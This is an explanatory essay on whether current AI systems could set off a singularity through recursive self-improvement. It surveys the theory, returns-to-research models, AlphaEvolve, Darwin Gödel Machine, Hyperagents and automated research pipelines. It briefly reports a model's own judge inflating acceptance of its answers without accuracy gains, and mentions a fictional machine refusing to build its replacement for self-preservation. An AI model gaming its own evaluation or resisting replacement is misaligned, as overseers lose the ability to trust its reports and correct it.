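# Could any current application produce the technological singularity, and what would have to change?

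## What the singularity is and how self-improvement could lead to it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point past which machines drive technical progress faster than people can understand or control it. The usual account is that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The idea is more than sixty years old, but for most of that time no machine existed that it could apply to. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, so it is possible to ask whether particular systems could start this process.

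No application on sale in late 2026 looks able to produce the singularity. Nobody has shown one that can work out how to make a better model, train it, check that it is better and set it to work on the next one, all without help. The serious candidate is the whole research process of a leading AI company, in which people, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without someone directing each step) and very large data centres together produce the next model. Even that process seems to fall short for now. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge that automating AI research and development has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, by which they mean a speed-up that packs years of AI advances into months or less. They think newer systems are probably getting close. Some of these researchers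 work at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies in question, so they are well placed to know but also have a stake in the answer.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, gave the argument its standard form. In outline, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
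2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concludes that the first such machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

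Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is hard to deny. The problem is the move from step 3 to step 4. An explosion requires each better machine to design a still better one, many times over, and Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good leaves this repetition implicit. Good does consider one way it could stop, taken from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. He answers that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. He does not consider the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last, which is the subject of most of the later dispute.

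A few years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) required only a machine "good enough" to start designing a better one. This is a much lower bar than surpassing everyone at everything. It is also more useful for judging present systems, which are far ahead of people at some kinds of work and behind them at others, because a machine could be hopeless at most things and still be good enough at designing a better machine.

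### Vinge's word and Chalmers's repair

Good did not call this a singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in conversation in the 1950s for a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, but he seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Its present meaning comes from the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He draws an analogy with evolution, in which animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such trials much faster still would outpace people in the same way.

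Vinge insists that greater-than-human intelligence is essential to the singularity. Without it, he expects only a glut of technical riches that is never properly absorbed, so fast progress alone would not meet his test. He also describes what the result would be like for the people watching, who could no longer predict much, whereas Good describes a mechanism. That mechanism could operate at a pace people were able to follow. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

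The philosopher David Chalmers later tried, in *The Singularity* (2010), to state the argument clearly enough that an opponent could identify exactly which claim to reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He claims that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step would follow fairly soon unless something intervenes, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop.

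The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing more of it, or doing it better, does not produce geniuses. Machine learning is different because people can improve the learning method or run it for longer. Chalmers calls such a method extendible.

The move from AI+ to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion, which Chalmers turns into a proof by induction. The proof starts with the first system that is more intelligent than its creator, by a margin δ. If every system in the series can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ, intelligence keeps rising and the series eventually reaches AI++. The proof depends on that assumption, which Chalmers supports with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent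 systems.

Chalmers calls this the most promising place to resist the argument. Intelligence may have a ceiling, greater intelligence may not bring greater skill at design, or returns may diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent. In that last case, every system builds a better one, but there is no explosion because the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. The induction works only if the gains stay large as well as positive.

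Chalmers makes two further points that matter for present systems. First, the argument depends on how one measures intelligence. If it works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Second, the argument doesn't have to be about intelligence. It requires only a capacity that systems can use to create systems with more of it, and a link between that capacity and something people care about. His example is programming ability. He also allows that a system well below human level overall could start the process of self-improvement if it had the right capacity, though he finds it far from obvious that such systems will exist.

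### What counts as a singularity, and as self-improvement

In futurism, "singularity" is used loosely for any technological change so fast that its consequences are unpredictable, though Chalmers reserves the word for Good's recursive intelligence explosion. The word has a more exact meaning in mathematics, where it refers to a quantity growing without limit within a finite time.

A version that Chalmers takes from an early essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows what that would involve. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point the speed has doubled infinitely many times. Under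 ordinary exponential growth, such as doubling every six months, the speed would become very large but still be finite on any given date.

Ord thinks people in the field believe that a curve that goes to infinity might fit the facts well for a while, perhaps across a huge range of capability, before some limit takes hold. He doubts that any of them expect a real quantity to reach infinity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, likewise expect in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that growth in any finite system will level off into an S-curve well before the date of the infinity. They also note that people now use "Singularity" for rapid AI take-off even when the mathematics contains no singularity. So the futurist singularity does not depend on the mathematical one. A thousandfold improvement in a year followed by a plateau could leave people unable to follow what had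 happened, even though nothing reached infinity. A mathematical singularity also doesn't establish a futurist one, because an equation in which software efficiency goes to infinity doesn't show whether people would still be in charge.

"Recursive self-improvement" also covers a wide range. Ord uses it for cases where AI does anything from a small share of the work to all of it, whether or not the gains fizzle out. In that broad sense it has clearly begun, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes that some version of the loop already operates. We can call the process assisted while people do essential parts of the work and autonomous once they do not. Good foresaw an assisted stage, in which people and machines working closely together might perform the best intellectual feats until the ultraintelligent machine arrived.

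If people still do part of the work of building a new AI model, their part limits how much AI can speed up the whole job. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly, while people do the remaining tenth at their old pace and nothing can go ahead without them. The job then runs ten times as fast, and making the AI better at its share can't speed it up further. If people do only a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. A tenfold speed-up would be enormous by normal standards, but it would be a one-off gain. Exceeding it would require AI to take over some of the work people were still doing.

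### How companies make a model, and what it is that improves

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed procedure that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training is the search for good weights, and it happens in stages.

In pretraining, the network predicts each fragment of an enormous quantity of text from the fragments before it. After each batch, the training software compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to make the real text more probable. The resulting network contains a lot of knowledge but is not yet very useful for carrying out tasks.

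Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts problems, and a person, another model or an ordinary program scores the attempts. The software then adjusts the weights to make the kind of text that scored well more likely. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes a good part of the recent gains in coding and mathematics to the variant in which a program can check the answer automatically. AI research consists largely of code, which suits this method well. Deciding which research is worth doing is much harder to score, and Salvaggio argues that progress in coding does not show progress in making those decisions.

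A training run alone can take three months or more. Staff and sometimes outside evaluators then test what the model can do and what it might do wrong, and the company copies the finished weights onto the machines that will run it. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. Chan and colleagues note that they do this with the systems that matter most for AI research.

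After that the weights stay as they are. When someone types a question, the servers use the weights to compute an answer but don't change them. Changing them takes a separate calculation, which needs a target or a score to work back from, and a company that has just tested a model has good reason not to let it change. A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation because the program feeds it the whole conversation again at each turn. Memory features work in much the same way, by storing notes and adding them to later conversations, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

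So a model on its own does not improve through use, but an application might. An application is a model together with the software, tools, permissions and computing power through which people use it. A coding agent, for example, can improve the application by writing itself better tools or instructions, though the model's unchanged weights put some limit on this. With enough chips, training data and permission to use them, the same agent could also start a training run. That run would produce a different model, and someone or something would still have to test whether it is better and, if so, replace the old model with it.

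At that point the agent is doing what an AI company does. The company's research process includes the choice of ideas, the experiments, the data, the large training runs, the tests, and the decision to use the result in the next round. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and the most sensible answer seems to be this process. An organisation replaces one set of weights with another, rather than a set rebuilding itself, and it uses the current set for more of that work. A product that anyone can buy may contain the same model that a laboratory's own researchers use, but it lacks the rest of the laboratory's research process.

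Chan and colleagues describe how such a process could reinforce itself, with better AI acting as a larger and faster research workforce that produces still better AI. They concentrate on software (algorithms, code, data and procedures) because a company can use an improved program in its research almost at once, while better chips require factories and take years. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

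### Returns to research

Chalmers used his figures of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent to raise the question of whether that loop speeds up or dies away. Economists have since found a way to study this without measuring intelligence. They examine how research affects the efficiency of AI software, which is roughly the amount of useful work one gets from a given amount of computing.

The returns to research, written r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If doubling the research doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, which is two doublings, r is 2 (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the same definition in terms of growth rates, so that when inputs grow at g per cent, outputs grow at g times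 r per cent.

Suppose that AI does all the research, the stock of computing power is fixed, and twice as many AI researchers working in parallel get exactly twice as much done. Suppose also that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, but each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. At r = 1, the research needed doubles along with the workforce, so every later doubling also takes six months.

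At r = 0.7, the second doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the first. The workforce has only doubled, so the second doubling takes about 8.1 months. At r = 1.5, it needs about 1.6 times as much research, which a doubled workforce completes in 4.8 months. In each case, the time per doubling keeps changing by the same ratio, so the three cases soon diverge widely.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Exponent in the growth equation |
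|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | about 7 years | about 27 years | 0.57 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | about 3 weeks | about 26 months | 1.33 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Any r that stays above 1 eventually produces one. If r is 0.7, efficiency keeps rising forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The uncertainty range of Tadepalli's estimate of r for AI software includes values both above and below 1.

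The worked case holds r constant, although the easy discoveries may run out. It also treats improvement as perfectly smooth, which ignores generation time, the months it takes to build and test a successor. And r concerns only how much research labour the chips can supply. Ord remarks that a model of this kind describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, more than an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli points out that if quantity were all that counted, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Hardly anyone believes they would. But AI could use its research time to become more capable as well as cheaper to run, which is why Ord thinks the efficiency model may work as a lower bound.

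Readers who go to the papers should also know that they do not all mean the same thing by r. The usual growth equation, in the form Ord gives it, is

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

where A is efficiency, C is computing power, δ is a constant for research productivity, λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way (it is 1 when they do not) and β for ideas getting harder to find. In these terms the returns to research are λ/β. Ord, however, gives the name r to the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write φ for 1 − β and state the condition for an explosion as a sum, φ + λ > 1, in the case where AI labour can readily stand in for computing power in research. They point out that other work puts it as a fraction, λ/(1 − φ) > 1.

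All of these have their threshold at λ = β, so they agree on whether progress accelerates. Elsewhere their values differ, sometimes by a lot, as the last column of the table shows. With no loss from parallel work, the exponent stays below 2 however high the returns go, and an exponent of 1.8 corresponds to returns of 5.

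## Existing systems that improve AI, and where each one stops

The growth equation describes a loop in which AI already does all the research. To see how near any existing system comes to that, we can ask four things about it:

1. Can it change what determines its own ability?
2. Can it tell whether a change is an improvement?
3. Does the gain make it better at improving?
4. Can it obtain the computing power, data and permission for another round without people?

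A system can produce the intelligence explosion Good described only if the answer to all four questions is yes, and we can infer little about the other answers from a single yes. A program might judge its own changes perfectly but have no chips to run the next round on. Another might have plenty of chips but get no better at research from one round to the next. It would then produce steady progress, as any good tool does, but the progress wouldn't accelerate.

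Genewein and colleagues divide self-improvement into three mechanisms and compare each with a way humans became more capable. First, AI systems can improve the code and design of their successors, which corresponds to genes. Second, they can produce data that later systems learn from or look up, such as proofs, software tools and notes, which corresponds to culture. Third, many agents can divide work among themselves, specialise, and use the resources they save to run more agents. The human example is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

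People owe their recent gains mainly to culture and cooperation, because genes change slowly. An AI system's code can be rewritten in minutes, so the balance could be quite different for AI. Of code, data and cooperation, cooperation looks like the weakest source of improvement at present. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, because the agents are copies of one general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. A large team of agents is therefore mostly a faster way to work on code or data.

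### Game-playing programs and other narrow software

Most software cannot change itself, but compilers are a partial exception. A compiler turns the code people write into instructions a processor can run, and programmers often use a compiler to compile itself. If they add a new method for making programs faster, they can compile the compiler, then compile it again with the result, and the compiler itself will run faster. A third pass produces exactly the same program as the second. The faster compiler has no new methods for speeding up programs, so a programmer has to think of the next one.

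AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is a more serious case because its loop is recursive. It starts with the rules of the game and an untrained network. Given a position, the network outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses this output to look further ahead, so it usually finds a better move than the network would have picked by itself. The program repeatedly plays itself in this way, and training adjusts the network to pick the moves the search selected and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

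AlphaZero changes its own weights and generates its own training data. The rules of the game determine who won, so the feedback it learns from is always correct. Each gain helps with the next round of training. AlphaZero reached superhuman play, but no intelligence explosion followed.

AlphaZero improves only through its training data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that in this kind of self-play, people design the learning algorithms, which stay fixed. A stronger AlphaZero produces better chess games to train on, but it is no better at inventing a network or a learning method. It therefore stops improving once its existing network and method have learned what they can from the game. In Chalmers's terms, AlphaZero has a self-amplifying capacity, playing chess, but that capacity has little connection to anything else people care about.

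Language models can copy part of this recipe. A company can have a model use a lot of computing on hard problems, keep the good answers and train the next model on them. This works if there is a reliable way to sort the good answers from the bad. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that when models are naively and repeatedly trained on their own output, their performance plateaus and even deteriorates. Letting the model do the sorting is also risky. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy, measured separately, did not change.

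### AlphaEvolve and the one per cent

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that works on code and design. A person gives it a description of a problem, a starting program, and an evaluator, which is another program that scores solutions. AlphaEvolve then does the following:

1. It puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt.
2. It has Google's Gemini models write altered versions. A fast model supplies many suggestions and a stronger one supplies deeper ones.
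3. It runs the new programs and scores them with the evaluator.
4. It stores the results in a database and picks programs from there for the next prompt.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the system had found a rule for scheduling jobs that recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It had also rewritten a circuit that went into a forthcoming AI chip. In addition, it sped up one of the kernels (small programs that each carry out one heavily used calculation on the chips) used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it had helped to train their successors. That October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the general situation as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (quoted in Scientific American), but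 added that this was not yet self-improving AI.

If every round cuts training time by 1 per cent, ten rounds cut it by slightly under 10 per cent (0.99^10 is about 0.904), and halving it takes 69 rounds. If every round has to wait for a new Gemini, and a training run lasts three months, 69 rounds take more than 17 years. For comparison, Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency ordinarily grows about threefold a year, which is a gain of 1 per cent roughly every three days.

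Even this assumes that another 1 per cent saving can always be found. Speeding up the kernel by 23 per cent cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. Reducing the kernel's running time to zero would therefore have saved about 5 per cent. Any further savings have to come from other parts of the process, which have limits of their own.

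The sum treats one early result as if it were the most AlphaEvolve could do. Google can run the system on many kernels at once. It sped up another widely used calculation by up to 32.5 per cent, and it cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Some later gains look much bigger. According to daily.dev's summary of a DeepMind update, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its models. A doubling equals 69 of our one-per-cent rounds. But Klarna's gain probably reflects inefficiency in the original code as much as AlphaEvolve's ability, and there is a limit to how much of that inefficiency can be removed.

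A more basic difficulty is that cheaper training barely makes AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements. It gives Google the same Gemini slightly sooner, or a slightly bigger one for the same money. Google DeepMind expects AlphaEvolve to improve as language models do, so most of the influence runs from better models to a better AlphaEvolve. In the other direction, a 23 per cent gain in one calculation amounted to only 1 per cent across the whole training run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this sort of loss in a mathematical model of the loop. In that model, only part of a potential gain survives the development process, and that part comes back after a delay, in a successor that has passed its tests.

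AlphaEvolve also depends on people to set its goals. The user typically provides the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and writing a good one can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematical experts using the system and found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what they rewarded, because flaws in the specification often appeared only in the results. Since 2025, Google Cloud has begun offering AlphaEvolve to businesses for problems such as delivery routes and advertising models, but the system still needs someone to provide the evaluator.

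### Why superhuman mathematics does not close the loop

The same 2025 announcement included a new way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AI has since gone far beyond this. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about how solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. Yet even systems this good at mathematics cannot simply work out how to improve themselves.

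Matrix multiplication is a good place to look for the answer because training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices. Mathematicians rate a method by its exponent, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. The school method has an exponent of 3, so doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by 8. In 2025 the lowest exponent proved possible was about 2.37, which lowers that factor to about 5.2. An exponent of 9/4 would lower it to about 4.8.

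Even an exponent of 9/4 would not necessarily make training models faster. An exponent describes how the number of steps grows as matrices become arbitrarily large, and it leaves out the method's fixed overhead. To multiply two n-by-n matrices, the school method needs on the order of n^3 steps and a 9/4 method n^2.25. At n = 16,384, a size that occurs in large language models, the 9/4 method needs fewer steps by a factor of n^0.75, or about 1,450, before overhead. If its overhead is more than about 1,450 times that of the school method, it is slower at this size. The methods behind the records up to 2025 had such large overheads that they would have been faster only on matrices far too big for any computer, and engineers never used them.

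Clever methods face obstacles besides arithmetic overhead. AI chips have circuits built for the ordinary method, and clever methods tend to move more data and accumulate larger rounding errors. Genewein and colleagues note that moving data can become the main bottleneck as models grow. The exponent doesn't account for any of this, so it isn't enough reason to expect faster training. Someone would have to build the method and time it against the ordinary one.

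AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by finding a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into pieces that suit the chips. This engineering improvement was worth more to Google's training than a theorem about 4-by-4 matrices.

One AI design could keep improving itself if it were superhuman at mathematics. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it more than twenty years ago and called it a Gödel machine. It rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will make it do better, so with a good enough theorem prover it could keep improving until it ran out of provable improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody has a practical one because it is impossible in practice to prove whether a change helps an AI system. For instance, an extra testing tool for a coding agent may suit one model and confuse another, depending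 on how each was trained, so the only way to find out whether it helps is to try it.

A proof checker can confirm a proof in minutes. The nearest equivalent for a proposed change to how a company trains its models is to train one and test it, which can take months and a great deal of computing, and even then the answer depends on the tests. Checked proofs make good training examples, so a model could get better at proofs by learning from its own, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. That skill may carry over to choosing experiments and interpreting their results, but the proofs themselves don't show that it does.

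### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the requirement of proof with trial and error. It begins with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature for itself and adds it to its own code. The system tries the new version on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well. It keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, including mediocre ones, since these sometimes lead to good ones later.

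After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped other models. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5 per cent in the evolved agent, compared with 19 per cent in the original.

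Those scores were notable in 2025 and aren't now, but the design still shows what such systems can and can't change. The language model inside stayed frozen, and the system could not change how it chose parents or maintained its archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that an agent of this kind could in principle rewrite its own training script and produce a new model, but they left that for later because of the computing it would take. A single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

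The argument that a gain feeds back assumes that an agent that improves at its task also improves at editing its own code. This should hold for programming, because editing one's own code is a programming task, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at modifying its code. Even in programming the feedback was incomplete, because people had written the step that tells each agent what to improve, and the agents could not change it.

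*Hyperagents*, which shares some of the same researchers, removes that restriction. Its agents can edit the procedure that generates improvements as well as the part that does the task. They used this freedom to give themselves a record of scores across versions, and a memory of what had worked and why. The results on programming were much like those of the earlier system, with Polyglot scores rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. The more interesting experiment tested whether the agents had become better at improving:

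1. The researchers let agents evolve on two jobs, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot.
2. They took the evolved improvement procedure and held it fixed.
3. They gave it a new job, which was to build an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, starting from the same simple agent as before and with 50 attempts.

The evolved procedure produced a grader with a median gain of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human graders. The original procedure had a median gain of zero with the same starting agent and number of attempts.

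This is good evidence that the improver itself improved, and such evidence is rare. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with equal budgets. Without such a comparison, a score may rise only because the system had more tries. Only 22 per cent of the 90 studies checked two or more reruns of the whole loop, so luck could also explain some of the reported gains. The original Darwin Gödel Machine beat a version whose improver stayed fixed, but Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison shows only that letting the improver change helped over a whole run.

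However, I would not read too much into the size of the *Hyperagents* effect. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain must come from fixing the format. The advantage also faded when agents with and without the evolved procedure could both keep improving themselves. After 200 rounds, agents that started with the procedure reached 0.64 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the improvements had started to compound, the lead should have grown over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Their language models, tasks and tests all stayed fixed.

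Other successors follow the same pattern. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which writes itself new tools while working on a task. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the software around a research agent and keeps the changes that hold up on separate benchmarks. It also notes that developers of software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops like these, in which the model stays frozen, so the phrase in a paper's title may not mean that the model itself changes.

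Freezing the model may not make such a loop harmless, or even slow. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off if the set of changes the agent can reach stays the same, and can keep accelerating only while that set grows. Better tools in the software around the model might enlarge the set for a while, even if the model itself doesn't change. If so, a frozen model guarantees an eventual ceiling but doesn't determine how high it is or how fast an agent might approach it. Results so far look more like levelling off than acceleration, though the experiments are small and cheap by the standards of an AI company.

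### Automated researchers

An automated research pipeline is supposed to find its own problem, whereas the systems described so far start from one that someone has set. Chan and colleagues mention a pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, which passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Lu and colleagues published this line of work in *Nature* in March 2026.

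A pipeline like the AI Scientist-v2 covers more of the research process than AlphaEvolve does, but it ends in a paper. The pipeline doesn't improve until someone reads the paper, decides that the finding is worth using and builds it into the next model. Passing review at a workshop is also fairly weak evidence that an idea would improve a leading model. The pipeline's own judgement was weak evidence too. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested a reviewing agent from the AI Scientist-v2, it correctly predicted conferences' decisions to accept or reject papers 63 per cent of the time. Even a perfect score would show only that the agent agreed with reviewers, who are often wrong about which ideas will matter.

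In the same month, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop called autoresearch. It gives a coding agent the program that trains a small language model. The agent changes the program, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the predictions improve. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another. A person writes the instructions and can leave the loop running overnight.

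Unlike the paper pipeline, this loop can test each idea quickly and fairly objectively. It can do so because its experiments are small, but a change that helps in five minutes of training may not help in three months of it. More importantly, the loop improves the small model but not the agent doing the research, so the hundredth experiment benefits from notes on the first ninety-nine but not from a more capable agent. For the agent to improve itself, it would have to train a model good enough to replace the one it runs on.

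The startup Recursive Superintelligence has tried something closer to that scale. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes a coding model, released in October 2026, that a small team of people and agents built from scratch in under four months. The company's automated system, the Eureka Machine, proposes ideas, implements them, tests them and uses the results to choose what to try next. It helped with nearly every part of the work, including the training data. It searched for a network design that would run well on a laptop and settled on one with 40 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active at a time. It also found a way to store the model more compactly that needed close to half as many training steps as the method it started from. Constantin (2026) reports in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that the system also wrote low-level code for running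 the model, which Nvidia says made Flint 55 per cent faster on one of its machines.

The Eureka Machine brings more parts of model-building into one automated loop than any other project here. AlphaEvolve cut 1 per cent from a process that people otherwise ran, while the Eureka Machine took part in the whole process of producing a new model. But "helped" could still mean that people did much of the work, and people decided to build a fast coding model for laptops and chose the benchmarks it should do well on. Flint is also unlikely to replace whatever models did the research. Recursive advises users to break complex work into smaller tasks and warns that Flint may need more guidance than larger closed models. The company says it aims for a research process that improves with each model it produces, starting with Flint. To show that, it would need to put a model it had built back into the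 Eureka Machine and find that the machine did better research.

Three months before that release, Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, asked researchers what was missing. Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Yang called verification "the real gap". Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* and co-founded Recursive, was more hopeful and thought that solutions to all the obstacles exist but need refining. Even so, and although Recursive had raised more than 650 million dollars to build self-improving AI, Clune put the chance of achieving it at only about 10 per cent within two years, though 50 per cent within five.

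### Chat assistants and coding agents on sale

People who worry about a singularity often have ChatGPT or a coding agent in mind. A customer's assistant has no access to its own weights, which sit on the vendor's servers, so it can change only its notes, instructions and tools. Its judgement is decent for software that comes with tests and much less reliable for anything else. Better tools may help it write still better tools, but as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, these gains leave the underlying model unchanged. Each session also uses computing that somebody pays for, within limits the vendor sets.

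Models with downloadable weights differ in that outsiders can retrain them. Flint's licence lets anyone modify it, so a person could set an agent running on Flint to retrain Flint. Nothing technical prevents this, and it might well produce a version that was better at some narrow job. A general improvement would be harder. Building the original took a funded company months, using an automated research system that isn't included in the download, and the agent would have to do better with whatever chips its owner could afford.

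Assistants may contribute more to self-improvement through the data they generate than by modifying themselves. Genewein and colleagues suggest that when a system serves millions or billions of people and spends extra computing on improving its answers, those answers can become good training material, just beyond what the current model would produce unaided. They think this may already be happening. If so, ordinary chatbot use is part of a recursive process, but the chatbot only supplies the data, while the company collects it, sorts it and retrains the model.

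| System | Can it change what determines its ability? | Can it tell whether a change helps? | Does the gain make it better at improving? | Can it get another round without people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Its weights, but not its learning method | Yes, from the rules of the game | Yes, at that game, until it levels off | It makes its own data; people supply the chips |
| AlphaEvolve | Some of the code that trains the models it uses | Yes, if a person has supplied an evaluator | Very slightly | No |
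| Darwin Gödel Machine, *Hyperagents* | Its tools and working methods, but not its model | On fixed benchmarks | Somewhat, with no sign of acceleration | No; people set the budget and tasks |
| Paper-writing pipeline | No; it produces a paper | Weakly | Only if people use the findings | No |
| Karpathy's loop | No; it improves a separate small model | Yes, at small scale | No | No; it runs unattended on a machine that its owner provides |
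| Eureka Machine | Nearly every part of a separate model | On benchmarks and speed tests that suit the target | Not shown so far | No |
| Assistants and coding agents on sale | Notes, instructions and tools | For software with tests | A little | No |

Each of the first three columns contains at least one answer close to a yes, but combining those systems may not produce a complete loop, because most of those answers depend on a restricted setting. AlphaZero can score its games perfectly because chess has rules, and Karpathy's agent can evaluate changes quickly because its model is tiny. A system that improves across the board needs a measure of general ability that is fast, detailed and still trustworthy once the system is better than the people checking it, and nobody has one. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem and think self-improvement might stall or go wrong without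 such a measure.

The last column has more to do with ownership. A program can't order a hundred thousand chips, but the people who run it may already have them, along with the weights of a leading model and the authority to replace that model. Only a handful of companies have all three, and they are using agents much like these to do their own research.

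## The view that the process has begun inside AI companies

When people at these companies claim that self-improvement has begun, they mean that the company as a whole, including its staff, models, data centres and training process, is improving itself. The company gives its existing models a growing share of the work of building each new model.

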